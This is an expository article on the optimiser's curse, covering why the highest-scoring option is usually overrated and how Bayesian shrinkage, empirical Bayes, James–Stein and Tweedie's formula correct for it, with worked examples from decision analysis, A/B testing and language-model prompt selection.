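# Correcting the optimiser's curse with shrinkage and independent re-evaluation

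## What is the optimiser's curse, and how large is it?

The optimiser's curse is a statistical effect in which the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named it in their 2006 decision analysis paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, and attributed it to choosing the option with the highest estimate. It occurs when a firm ranks investment projects, an engineer tests several models and keeps the best, or a program generates many answers and returns the one with the top score.

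A *plan* is any option that someone can score and choose, such as a sequence of actions, a policy or a generated answer. A *planner* is the process that proposes plans and searches among them. An *evaluator* is whatever assigns a plan its *score*, such as a learned model, a test set or a panel of judges. A plan's *true value* is how good it is by the standard that the score should estimate. Smith and Winkler thought of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, whereas the actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job. The *evaluator error* is the score minus the true value, so a positive error means that the evaluator overrated the plan. The *winner* is the plan with the highest score among those considered.

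"Unbiased" also needs an exact meaning. Write μᵢ for the true value of plan i and Vᵢ for its score. Scores are unbiased when, given the true values of all the plans, each score equals the true value on average:

E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every plan i.

This guarantee applies to plans chosen before anyone sees the scores. If a person picks plan 7 in advance, its score will be neither too high nor too low on average, but there is no such guarantee if they pick plan 7 because it scored highest.

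### Why unbiased scores mislead

A plan can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overestimated it. Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), an economic analysis of why firms demand so much of new projects, explains the resulting bias as regression to the mean. Before any measurement, upward and downward errors are equally likely. Among projects that measured well above average, upward errors are more common, because they help lift projects into that group. If the staff measured one of these projects again, with a fresh error, the second figure would probably be lower. The reverse holds for projects that measured badly, but firms don't adopt those projects and so don't discover that they were underrated.

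There is also a short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or their independence. Call the winner w and the truly best plan b. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, because w won. The winner's true value is at most b's true value, because b is the best. Together these give

score(w) − true(w) ≥ score(b) − true(b).

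The truly best plan, b, does not depend on the scores, so it counts as a plan named in advance. If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side therefore averages zero, and the left-hand side averages zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) add in *What causes post-decision disappointment?* that the left-hand side's average is strictly positive if a plan other than the best has some chance of being chosen.

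Even if each plan's estimate is right on average, the winning plan's estimate is too high on average, because the errors affect which plan wins. A plan is more likely to win if the evaluator happened to overrate it.

Taking the top-scoring plan may still be the right decision even when the naive estimate of what it will yield is too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

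### Where the idea came from

Smith and Winkler named the effect, but others had noticed it earlier. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, wrote about the poor returns that oil companies had earned on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their explanation in *The Winner's Curse*. Each company bidding for a tract gets an estimate from its own experts. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to bid highest, so the tract goes to a company that has overvalued it. Thaler also describes a classroom version by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

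An auction has many bidders with one estimate each of the same object, whereas a planner has many estimates of different objects. In both cases somebody keeps the largest of several noisy numbers and believes it. (The term "winner's curse" has since spread well beyond auctions, with more than one definition.)

The version with a single decision maker goes back at least to corporate finance in the 1970s. According to Rasmusen, Brown observed in 1974 that measurements of adopted projects will look overoptimistic simply because firms do not adopt the projects that measured low. Rasmusen also cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at large American firms, in which 80% thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of the officers, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience, but selection would produce overstated forecasts among adopted projects even if every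 forecaster were honest and experienced.

In 1984, Harrison and March called the gap between the realised value and the estimate "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler adopted the term, showed how large the disappointment can be, and proposed a Bayesian correction. In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues independently reached much the same result for decision trees that involve choosing between two options in each of many situations. They found that averaging the estimates of the preferred options overstates the value of the whole tree.

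### A hundred plans

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1. An evaluator scores each plan once, with an independent error that is also normal with mean 0 and SD 1, so the scores are unbiased. The planner keeps the plan with the highest score. On average, that plan's score is about 3.55, but its true value is about 1.77.

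Both figures rest on a third one, the average size of the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected distance between the largest and the smallest of 100 such draws as 5.015. The distribution is symmetric about zero, so the largest draw lies as far above zero, on average, as the smallest lies below it. Half the range is therefore the expected maximum, 2.51. For n draws the exact expression, which follows from a formula in Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, is

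κₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below x.

Each score is a true value plus an independent error, so their variances add. The scores therefore have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and an SD of √2, about 1.41. They are 100 draws from a normal distribution √2 times as wide as the standard one, so the highest score averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55.

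In this example, the score is the sum of the true value and the error, which are independent and have the same distribution. Each therefore makes up half of any given score on average. With a score of 3.55, the winner is worth 1.77 on average, and the evaluator has overrated it by 1.77.

So the reported score of 3.55 is twice the plan's true value of 1.77. The search is still useful, because a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. A perfect evaluator would have found a plan worth 2.51, so the planner who trusts the noisy scores gets roughly 70% of the maximum and is wrong only in expecting 3.55.

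Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula for the general normal case. If the true values have SD s and independent errors have SD e, a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average plan is real. The rest is overstatement, and its expected size is

e² / √(s² + e²) × κₙ.

With s = e = 1 and n = 100, this is 2.51/1.41, or 1.77 again. The averages below are for the same 100 plans, with only the evaluator's noise changed.

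| SD of the evaluator's error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The noisiest of the three evaluators selects the winner with the highest score but the lowest true value. Ranking the evaluators by their top scores alone would exactly reverse their correct order.

Hu and Tang also checked the formula against real evaluations. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 test items. They then randomly split the items into a small mock selection set and a remainder, picked the best rewrite on the first part, and measured its performance on the second. With 16 selection items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead over the average rewrite on the other items, depending on the language model and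 task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064. It somewhat overestimated the share where the true effects had heavy tails.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias grows with the number of plans, but slowly. Smith and Winkler began with three options that all have a true value of exactly zero and whose scores are independent and normal with an SD of 1. The winner's score is the largest of three standard normal draws and averages 0.85, all of it error. On any scale, then, the bias with three equal options is 85% of the SD of the scores. Their figures for other numbers of options, which Ben-Haim reprints, rise from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give 1.74 for fifteen. For 30 options it is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook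 on artificial intelligence quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 100 it is the 2.51 from above, and the same integral gives 3.24 for 1,000 options and 3.85 for 10,000.

Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 thus adds only 1.34 SDs. The maximum of n normal draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n), the leading term in the centring formula that Ma and Tian (2025) study. This approximation is crude for ordinary numbers of draws. It gives 3.03 for 100 draws, and Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four draws, when the correct value is 1.03. The slow growth rate assumes that the extra options are independent draws from the same pool and that their errors have normal tails.

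The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler remark that equal options are the worst case, because even perfect scores would be equal. To see how fast the bias falls, they placed the three true values at −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the SD of the errors at 1. The figures in the 2006 paper were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

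| Separation Δ | Bias as printed in 2006 | Corrected bias | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of one SD the bias is 0.54, about two and a half times the printed figure. The old numbers still circulate; Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce them. Smith and Winkler blame an error in their simulation model but do not describe it. A recalculation suggests that the winner's score was compared with the true value of the *best* option instead of the option *chosen*. This mistake is easy to make, and it hides the cases in which the curse does most harm. At Δ = 2 the winner's score averages about 2.05, which is 0.05 above the true value of the best option, matching the printed figure. In 8% of cases,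 however, the winner is one of the other options, which are worth 2 or 4 less. Measured against the true value of the chosen option, the gap is 0.21.

The bias is also smaller when the plans share errors, because a shared error doesn't change which plan scores highest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with a score that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and then the winner is overrated. If the errors always go the same way, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's score is right on average.

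Testing all candidates on the same items can greatly reduce the winner's bias. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight ways of prompting and running one language model, with a budget of 64 test items. In one design all eight candidates answered the same 64 items, and in the other each answered 8 items of its own. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of hard questions, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points with shared items and by about 21 with separate ones. Part of the advantage is that each shared item tests all eight candidates, so each candidate gets a longer test for the same budget. The rest arises because an unusually easy set of shared questions raises every candidate's score.

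Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit that holds even when the errors are not normal. If the errors of M plans are independent and average zero, the largest error is on average at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of their summed variances. For 100 plans with an error SD of 1, this limit is 7.04, compared with an average of 2.51 for normal errors. The extreme case is artificial, but the gap is a reason not to treat the normal figures as an upper limit.

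So far we have assumed that the evaluator is equally noisy on every plan. When it is not, the curse affects the choice as well as the estimate. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is reliable. The other nine can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine unreliable boxes hold 45 coins, so whoever takes it gets 15 fewer coins than the label states and 5 fewer than the reliable box holds. Options with noisy scores win too often because they are more likely to be badly overrated.

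### Sampling noise and systematic error

An evaluator's error on a plan has two parts. *Sampling noise* averages out over fresh, independent scores or test items. It includes the luck of which 16 questions ended up in a test set, or a judge's mood on the day. *Systematic error* remains however often the same evaluator scores the plan. For example, a panel of judges that favours long answers will overrate a long, empty answer every time.

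An evaluator can systematically overrate some plans and underrate others by just as much, so that its errors cancel across the whole pool and a check of its average accuracy would find nothing wrong. Its scores can even meet the definition of unbiased given earlier, because that definition fixes only the true values and averages over everything else, including the evaluator's quirks. Picking the top-scoring plan still favours plans that the evaluator overrates, just as it favours plans that got lucky draws.

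Vilkkumaa and Liesiö use "systematic" more narrowly, to mean a shift in the average of the estimates. In their example, four options are all worth 0, and the scores have an SD of 1 but centre on 0.5. The winner is overrated by 1.53 on average, of which 0.5 comes from the shift and 1.03 from selection. They fitted a model of this kind to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects and attributed only about 24% of the total cost overrun of $2.77 billion to the shift. A uniform shift is easy to correct, since subtracting a constant removes it without changing the ranking. No single constant corrects errors specific to particular plans, and their breakdown would count those errors as part of the selection effect.

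*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a harder case, in which a model predicts an outcome from the level of a treatment. The treatment is randomly assigned, the model is accurate on the data, and the analyst splits the sample, as is good practice. But the treatment level that the model rates highest is at the very end of the range, where the model is badly wrong, and the actual benefit of that level is zero. Splitting the sample does not help because the error comes from the form of the model and is present in every split.

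In the original 100-plan example, all the error was sampling noise. Suppose instead that half of the error variance is systematic. The winner still scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77, but the excess of 1.77 now consists of 0.89 from sampling noise and 0.89 from the evaluator's systematic error in favour of that plan. Rescoring by the same evaluator removes only the first part, so the new scores average 2.66, whether the evaluator rescores the plan once or a thousand times.

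## How does shrinking scores toward a prior remove the bias?

Smith and Winkler correct the optimiser's curse by lowering the winning plan's score, without scoring any plan again. They calculate the reduction using what the decision maker knew about such plans before the evaluator scored any of them.

The passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the procedure. The decision maker writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the plans' true values before anyone has seen a score. A second distribution describes how widely the scores scatter around the true values. Bayes' rule combines both distributions with the scores to give a *posterior*, the distribution of the true values given those scores. The decision maker then ranks the plans by their posterior means instead of their raw scores. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman recalls that he and two colleagues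 also arrived at a Bayesian correction in a 2007 paper and compared it with one that estimates the bias by simulation.

### The posterior mean in the normal model

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and SD s, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and SD e. Given a score V, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to the prior density at μ times the density of scoring V when the truth is μ:

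exp(−(μ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2e²).

As a function of μ this product is again a normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. The peak is where the derivative of the exponent is zero, which happens when

(μ − m) / s² = (V − μ) / e².

Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = m + B × (V − m), with B = s² / (s² + e²).

B is the *shrinkage factor*, the fraction of the score's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. It is close to 1 if the evaluator's errors are small compared with the spread of the true values, and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise.

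In the example with 100 plans, m is 0 and both SDs are 1, so B is 0.5. Shrinking reduces the winner's average score from 3.55 to 1.77, which is the winner's average true value. B is 0.8 for the more precise evaluator and 0.2 for the noisier one, so their top scores of 2.80 and 5.61 shrink to 2.24 and 1.12. These also match the true averages, so the shrunk scores rank the three evaluators correctly.

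The posterior's standard deviation is e × √B, or 0.71 in the example, so a plan that scored 3.55 has a 95% chance of being worth between about 0.4 and 3.2.

B does not include the number of plans, even though the bias grows with that number. The correction still grows with the bias because it removes a fixed share of the top score, which also rises as more plans are searched. With 10,000 plans instead of 100, the winner scores 5.44 on average, and halving this removes 2.72 instead of 1.77.

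One round of shrinkage is enough, although one commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it only yields a new batch of estimates with the same problem. The raw scores in the example have an SD of 1.41, while the true values have an SD of 1, so the raw scores are too spread out and the highest of them is too high. The shrunk scores have an SD of only 0.71, less than that of the true values. The largest of 100 draws with that SD averages 0.71 × 2.51, or 1.77, and no bias remains for a second round to remove.

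### Why the correction survives selection

Raw scores are unbiased before selection, but the highest one is biased upward. Why doesn't picking the plan with the highest posterior mean introduce the same bias?

According to Smith and Winkler, a raw score is right on average *given the true values*, while a posterior mean is right on average *given the scores*. The decision maker knows the scores but not the true values when choosing, so only the second kind of unbiasedness helps.

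The proof takes two lines. Let V now stand for the whole list of scores, and let Mᵢ = E[μᵢ | V] be the posterior mean of plan i. Let w be the plan that some rule picks using nothing except the scores. For any given list of scores, w is a fixed plan, as if someone had named it in advance. Therefore

E[μ_w | V] = M_w,

and averaging over all the lists of scores that could have come up gives

E[μ_w] = E[M_w].

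So the chosen plan's posterior mean equals its true value on average. This holds without assuming normal distributions or independent errors, and it holds for any rule that uses only the scores, such as keeping the ten best plans or every plan above a threshold. The first line of the argument fails for raw scores because they are unbiased when the true values are held fixed, and the winner still varies with the errors in that case.

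The proof applies only if the plans' true values come from the stated prior and the scores scatter around those values as the noise model specifies. Otherwise, the number the decision maker computes is not E[μᵢ | V].

García Rasines explains the result with a derivation in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*. Suppose someone looks only at plans that score above a threshold, and let p(μ) be the chance that a plan with true value μ passes. Good plans pass more often than bad ones, so among the surviving plans the prior density of μ is multiplied by a factor proportional to p(μ). The surviving scores are also inflated, most of all for bad plans, which need a lucky error to pass. Selection therefore divides the density of the surviving scores, given μ, by p(μ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so p(μ) cancels and the posterior is the same as without selection.

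Posterior means are unbiased given the scores, which makes them biased given the true values. The truly best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average, and its raw score also averages 2.51, but its shrunk score averages only 1.25. The decision maker can't correct this underestimate, because nobody knows which plan is truly the best.

Simulations agree with the proof. In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) simulated sets of ten drug treatments. The true effects had an SD of 1 and the measurement error had an SD of 2, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.2. Senn kept one treatment at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest measurement in another 500. A line fitted to true effects against measured ones had a slope of 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for those with the highest measurements. A treatment with a given measurement therefore had the same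 true effect on average, whichever way it was selected.

The result extends to margins of error. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 effects from a non-normal distribution, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 whose measurements stood out most clearly. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw measurements contained the true value for 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Intervals from the correct posterior contained it for 95.3% of the selected effects.

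Some evidence from practice also supports shrinkage. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) studied 167 experiments that Meta had run and then repeated on new samples. Shrinking the first results with a single normal prior, whose spread came from past experiments, brought them about 12% closer to the repeat results, even though it shrank the largest effects too much. The repeat results are also noisy, and no correction can remove that noise, so the figure probably understates the gain.

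### Dawid's paradox

Statisticians used to correcting for selection found this result hard to accept. Philip Dawid's 1994 paper, *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, set out the difficulty. As Senn reports, Dawid reasoned that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it needs no correction when someone chooses which quantity to estimate after seeing the results. Yet if the prior is very wide, B is close to 1 and the posterior mean is almost the winner's raw score, which everyone agrees is too high. It is hard to see why reaching nearly the same number through Bayes' rule would make it acceptable.

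Dawid blamed the standard priors for such problems, arguing that they assume an unreasonable amount of knowledge. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that someone who states a normal prior with a definite mean and SD is in the same position as someone who has already seen the true values of thousands of treatments. In an experiment with ten treatments, the measurements of nine add almost nothing to that knowledge, so it makes no difference whether the tenth came out above or below them. Even a very wide prior assumes a lot, because it implies that true values are typically enormous compared with the noise. If that were so, a high score would nearly always belong to a good plan.

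Senn's 2008 article considers a decision maker who knows less. The drugs under test might belong to one chemical class whose average effect is unknown. The other drugs' measurements then help to estimate that average, and so they change the point toward which the highest measurement should shrink. In Senn's example, the top drug measures 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the drugs are unrelated, the top drug's posterior mean is 2. If the class has 100 drugs and all are truly equally effective, Senn's formula gives about 1.0. Once the posterior accounts for the values of the other measurements, the top drug's rank adds no information.

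### Where the guarantee stops

The posterior must account for everything that influenced the choice. Senn describes a case where it doesn't, in which an experimenter takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. A planner would do the same by scoring one plan ten times and keeping only the highest score. With the SDs of the running example, that score exceeds the plan's true value by 1.54 on average. If the planner halves it, as though it were the only score, the result is still too high by 0.77 on average. The planner can remove this bias by using all ten scores, which here means multiplying their average by 10/11.

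If the other scores are lost, the calculation has to model the selection explicitly. Yekutieli illustrates this with students whose ability and exam error both have an SD of 1. In the first version, each student sits one exam, and those with a positive score go to college. A professor who meets a college student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the usual shrunk value. In the second version, a teacher makes predictions for every student but may use only positive scores, as if each student resat the exam until the score was positive. For a score of 1, the teacher should predict an ability of only 0.10. Selection inflates weak students' scores in both versions, but in the first it also excludes weak students, and the two effects cancel.

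Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for a company's experiments. If the company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, shrinkage with a good prior is enough. If it tests one change several times and looks only at the successful tests, it needs a further adjustment. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also questions the conventional view that a Bayesian can always ignore selection.

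Leaving out information can also make the correction too strong. Mudd and colleagues simulated a company that launches a change only if both clicks and revenue look good, and then estimates the effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. When the two effects were strongly correlated, shrinkage pulled the revenue estimates down much too far because the calculation ignored the good result on clicks, which was evidence of a good effect on revenue.

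The noise model can also fail less visibly, when e is set too low. In the formula, e is the SD of the whole evaluator error, including the systematic part. Shrinkage can correct for systematic error, which re-scoring by the same evaluator cannot, as long as that error varies from plan to plan like a random draw and its size is known. But an analyst who estimates e by having the evaluator score the same plans twice captures only the sampling noise. If half of the error variance in the running example is systematic, this analyst will set e² to 0.5 instead of 1 and shrink by a factor of two thirds. The winner's corrected score is then 2.36, still 0.59 too high. The correction is even less accurate when a planner steers toward the evaluator's errors, because the errors of the plans it proposes no longer follow the distribution in the model.

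### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all plans have the same prior and noise, they also have the same m and B. The posterior mean then rises linearly with the score, so shrinking doesn't change the ranking. The correction still matters to anyone who has to budget for the result or compare the winner with something outside the search. Suppose the decision maker already has a plan with a known value of 2.5. The new winner looks better than that plan at its raw score of 3.55, but worse at its shrunk score of 1.77.

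When the noise differs between plans, each plan has its own shrinkage factor, and the ranking can change. For example, a raffle ticket holder may take one prize from a table with one book and many widgets. The book is worth 10, and the ticket holder judges its value with an error SD of 1. Each widget is worth only 1 but is harder to judge, with an error SD of 4.

A widget appears to be worth more than 10 if its error exceeds 9, or 2.25 SDs, which happens to about one widget in 82. With 57 widgets, there is an even chance that at least one reads above 10. With 1,000, it is practically certain, and the highest reading averages about 14. So even if the ticket holder judges the book perfectly, a widget will almost certainly have the highest reading if there are enough of them. Each additional widget makes the outcome worse on average, whereas searching more plans in the earlier example with equal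 noise improved the winner's true value.

Suppose that, before looking at the table, the ticket holder expects prizes to be worth 2 on average, with an SD of 3. The book's shrinkage factor is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and a widget's is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36.

| Prize | Reading | Shrinkage factor | Shrunk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 10 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| Widget | 10 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Widget | 14 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
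| Widget | 22 | 0.36 | 9.2 |

A widget now needs a reading above 22 to beat a book with a reading of 10. That requires an error of more than 21, which occurs in about one in 13 million widgets. With 1,000 widgets available, the ticket holder almost always takes the book.

The ticket holder now makes the right choice, but the estimates for the widgets are still wrong. The widget with the highest reading out of 1,000 has a shrunk value of about 6.3 but is worth 1. This does not contradict the proof, because the prior is wrong for widgets. It describes prizes in general, whose true values are spread widely around 2, whereas every widget is worth 1. With 100 million widgets, about eight would have readings above 22, and the ticket holder would again choose a widget. Dawid warned of this kind of failure in a comment accompanying Senn's 2013 post, saying that conclusions can become enormously more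 sensitive to the choice of prior when someone selects by optimising. A ticket holder who knew enough about widgets to give them their own prior, with a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.5, would shrink a reading of 22 to about 1.3.

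## Where does the prior come from, and what if it is wrong?

The ticket holder could estimate the widgets well only with a prior made for widgets, and in most searches nobody has such a prior in advance. But when a search scores many plans, the scores are evidence of how much the plans differ, and *empirical Bayes* methods use them to estimate the prior.

### Estimating the prior from the scores

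An analyst who knows the error variance e² but not the prior can estimate the prior from the scores. The mean of the scores estimates the prior mean m, and their variance minus e² estimates the prior variance s². In the running example, the true values and the errors each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and the estimate of s² is 2 − 1 = 1. If some plans have noisier scores than others, the analyst can take each plan's squared distance from the mean score, subtract that plan's own noise variance and average the results, as Walters describes in the lecture slides *Empirical Bayes Methods*. Walters adds that the usual shrinkage formula remains the best straight-line predictor of the true values even if they are not normally distributed.

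A hundred plans give only a rough estimate of s. The standard error of the score variance is about 0.28, so the estimated shrinkage factor will usually fall between 0.30 and 0.61, whereas the correct value is 0.50. A winning plan that scored 3.55 would shrink to between 1.1 and 2.2.

A *hierarchical model* accounts for this uncertainty by treating m and s as unknowns with priors of their own. Smith and Winkler used one, as did Gelman and two colleagues, according to *The optimizer's curse*. By an approximation in Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, if the score is 3.55 and the estimated factor is 0.5, not knowing s raises the posterior SD from 0.71 to 0.75 when the estimate comes from about 100 other plans, and to 1.13 when it comes from only ten.

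The prior must be estimated from the scores of all the plans, including those that were not chosen. Suppose a company archives only the winner of each 100-plan search. The archived scores average 3.55, and their variance is only about 0.37, which is less than the noise variance of 1. The analyst would conclude that all plans are worth about 3.55 and, on average, would make no correction to the next winner's score. Published research has a similar problem, because journals print striking results more readily than dull ones. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) estimates a prior from 326,060 results in medical abstracts, and this requires an explicit model of which results get published.

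### The James–Stein estimator

The best-known estimator of this kind comes from a theorem that involves no prior. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that shrinking a group of scores reduces their total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. For n plans with normal errors, the version that shrinks toward the average score V̄ is

corrected score = V̄ + (1 − (n − 3)e² / S) × (Vᵢ − V̄),

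where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from V̄. The first bracket is an estimate of the shrinkage factor B. In the running example S averages 198, so the bracket is about 0.51. The theorem holds for four or more plans. If the true values really do follow a normal prior, estimating its spread costs little. With a known mean of zero and s = e, the expected error is 20% larger than with the exact prior for ten plans, and 2% larger for a hundred.

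Efron's chapter illustrates the estimator with 18 baseball players, using their batting averages after 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. The shrunk estimates had 28% of the total squared error of the raw averages. The four players with the best early records averaged .367 at first and .286 afterwards, and their shrunk estimates averaged .287.

The theorem is about total error, but someone who has picked a winner cares about one plan. Roberto Clemente, the early leader among the baseball players, had hit .400. The estimator predicted .294 and he went on to hit .346, so the shrunk figure was too low by about as much as the raw one was too high. Efron also simulated ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one with a true value of 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the outlier's squared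 error, from 1.08 to 2.04. One compromise is to cap the correction, for example at one noise SD. This raises Clemente's prediction to .334 and loses only about 10% of the overall gain.

Efron asks which other cases should supply the prior. An estimate for a widget should shrink toward the average for widgets, not books. When cases differ by degree, the analyst can shrink each estimate toward a fitted line instead of a single average. In Efron's example, kidney function declines with age, so a 55-year-old's score should shrink toward the typical score at 55. A planner could likewise shrink the scores of long answers toward the average score for long answers. But if the evaluator favours length, the fitted line has the same bias, so shrinking toward it doesn't remove the bias.

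### Tweedie's formula

Both methods above shrink along a straight line. Tweedie's formula allows a prior of any shape, and the analyst never has to work out what that shape is. According to Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956. For normal errors with SD e,

E[μ | V] = V + e² × (d/dV) log f(V),

where f is the density of all the scores, good and bad.

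The derivation is short. The density f(V) is an average, over the prior, of normal curves centred on the true values. Differentiating one of these curves with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/e². Averaging again gives

f′(V) = f(V) × (E[μ | V] − V) / e²,

and solving for E[μ | V] gives the formula. The prior affects the result only through f, which the analyst can estimate from the scores.

In the running example, f is a normal density with variance 2, so the slope of its logarithm is −V/2. A score of 3.55 becomes 3.55 − 3.55/2, about 1.77 as before. The slope matters because where the density is falling, more plans have true values just below V than just above it, so a score of V is more likely to be an overestimate.

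Geneticists use the formula on the thousands of effect sizes that a genome study produces. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how they first divide the range of scores into intervals of equal width to estimate the density. This works well in the middle of the range, but a winner lies at the end, where there are few scores and the slope is hard to estimate. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* reports the same problem with a related formula applied to insurance claims. That formula's estimates became erratic for customers with many claims, and assuming a particular family of priors gave more dependable results. So the analyst may still have to assume a shape for the prior when correcting the winner's score.

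### Eight rounds of changes to a chatbot

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applied empirical Bayes to a real sequence of winning versions of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health support. The SAGE system is a group of language-model agents that analyse Ash's conversations and rewrite its instructions. In each of eight cycles, the company tested one to three new versions against the current one on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, provided it passed safety checks. In the third cycle, no candidate beat the current version.

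Compounding the measured gains of the seven winners gives an improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal prior to all 19 candidates, including those that lost. The estimated mean effect was 1.02% with an SD of 1.88%, while the average standard error of a single test was 3.05%. They then shrank each winner's measured gain according to the noise in its own test.

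| Cycle | Standard error | Shrinkage factor | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | 2.74% | 0.32 | 2.45% | 1.48% |
| 4 | 4.46% | 0.15 | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 2.43% | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 2.42% | 0.38 | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | 2.16% | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07% | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. The first cycle had the second-largest measured gain, but it came from the noisiest test, and the correction puts it behind three other cycles.

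Much of the 13.2% total gain depends on the prior mean. With 19 candidates and this much noise, the standard error of that mean is roughly 0.8 percentage points, so the data hardly rule out an average effect of zero. With a prior mean of zero and the same spread, the total gain falls to about 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the fitted prior as exact.

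Zhu and colleagues also estimated the bias by simulation, drawing true effects and noisy measurements from the fitted model and picking a winner each time. Subtracting the simulated biases gave a total gain of 11.1%. The simulation checks the shrinkage step but not the prior, because both calculations use the same prior. Ash's overall next-day retention rose by 13.7% over the period, but other things in the app also changed, and they do not count this as confirmation.

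### When the noise model is wrong

An error of one unit in the prior mean shifts every corrected score by 1 − B. The shift is 0.5 in the running example and 0.8 for the evaluator with a noise SD of 2, so the prior matters more when the scores are noisier.

A mistake about the noise can do more damage. Suppose the analyst correctly takes s to be 1 but believes the evaluator's noise SD is 1 when it is 2. The top-scoring plan out of 100 scores 5.61 on average and is worth 1.12 on average. The correct shrinkage factor is 0.2, but the analyst will use 0.5 and expect a value of 2.80, which is two and a half times the true average.

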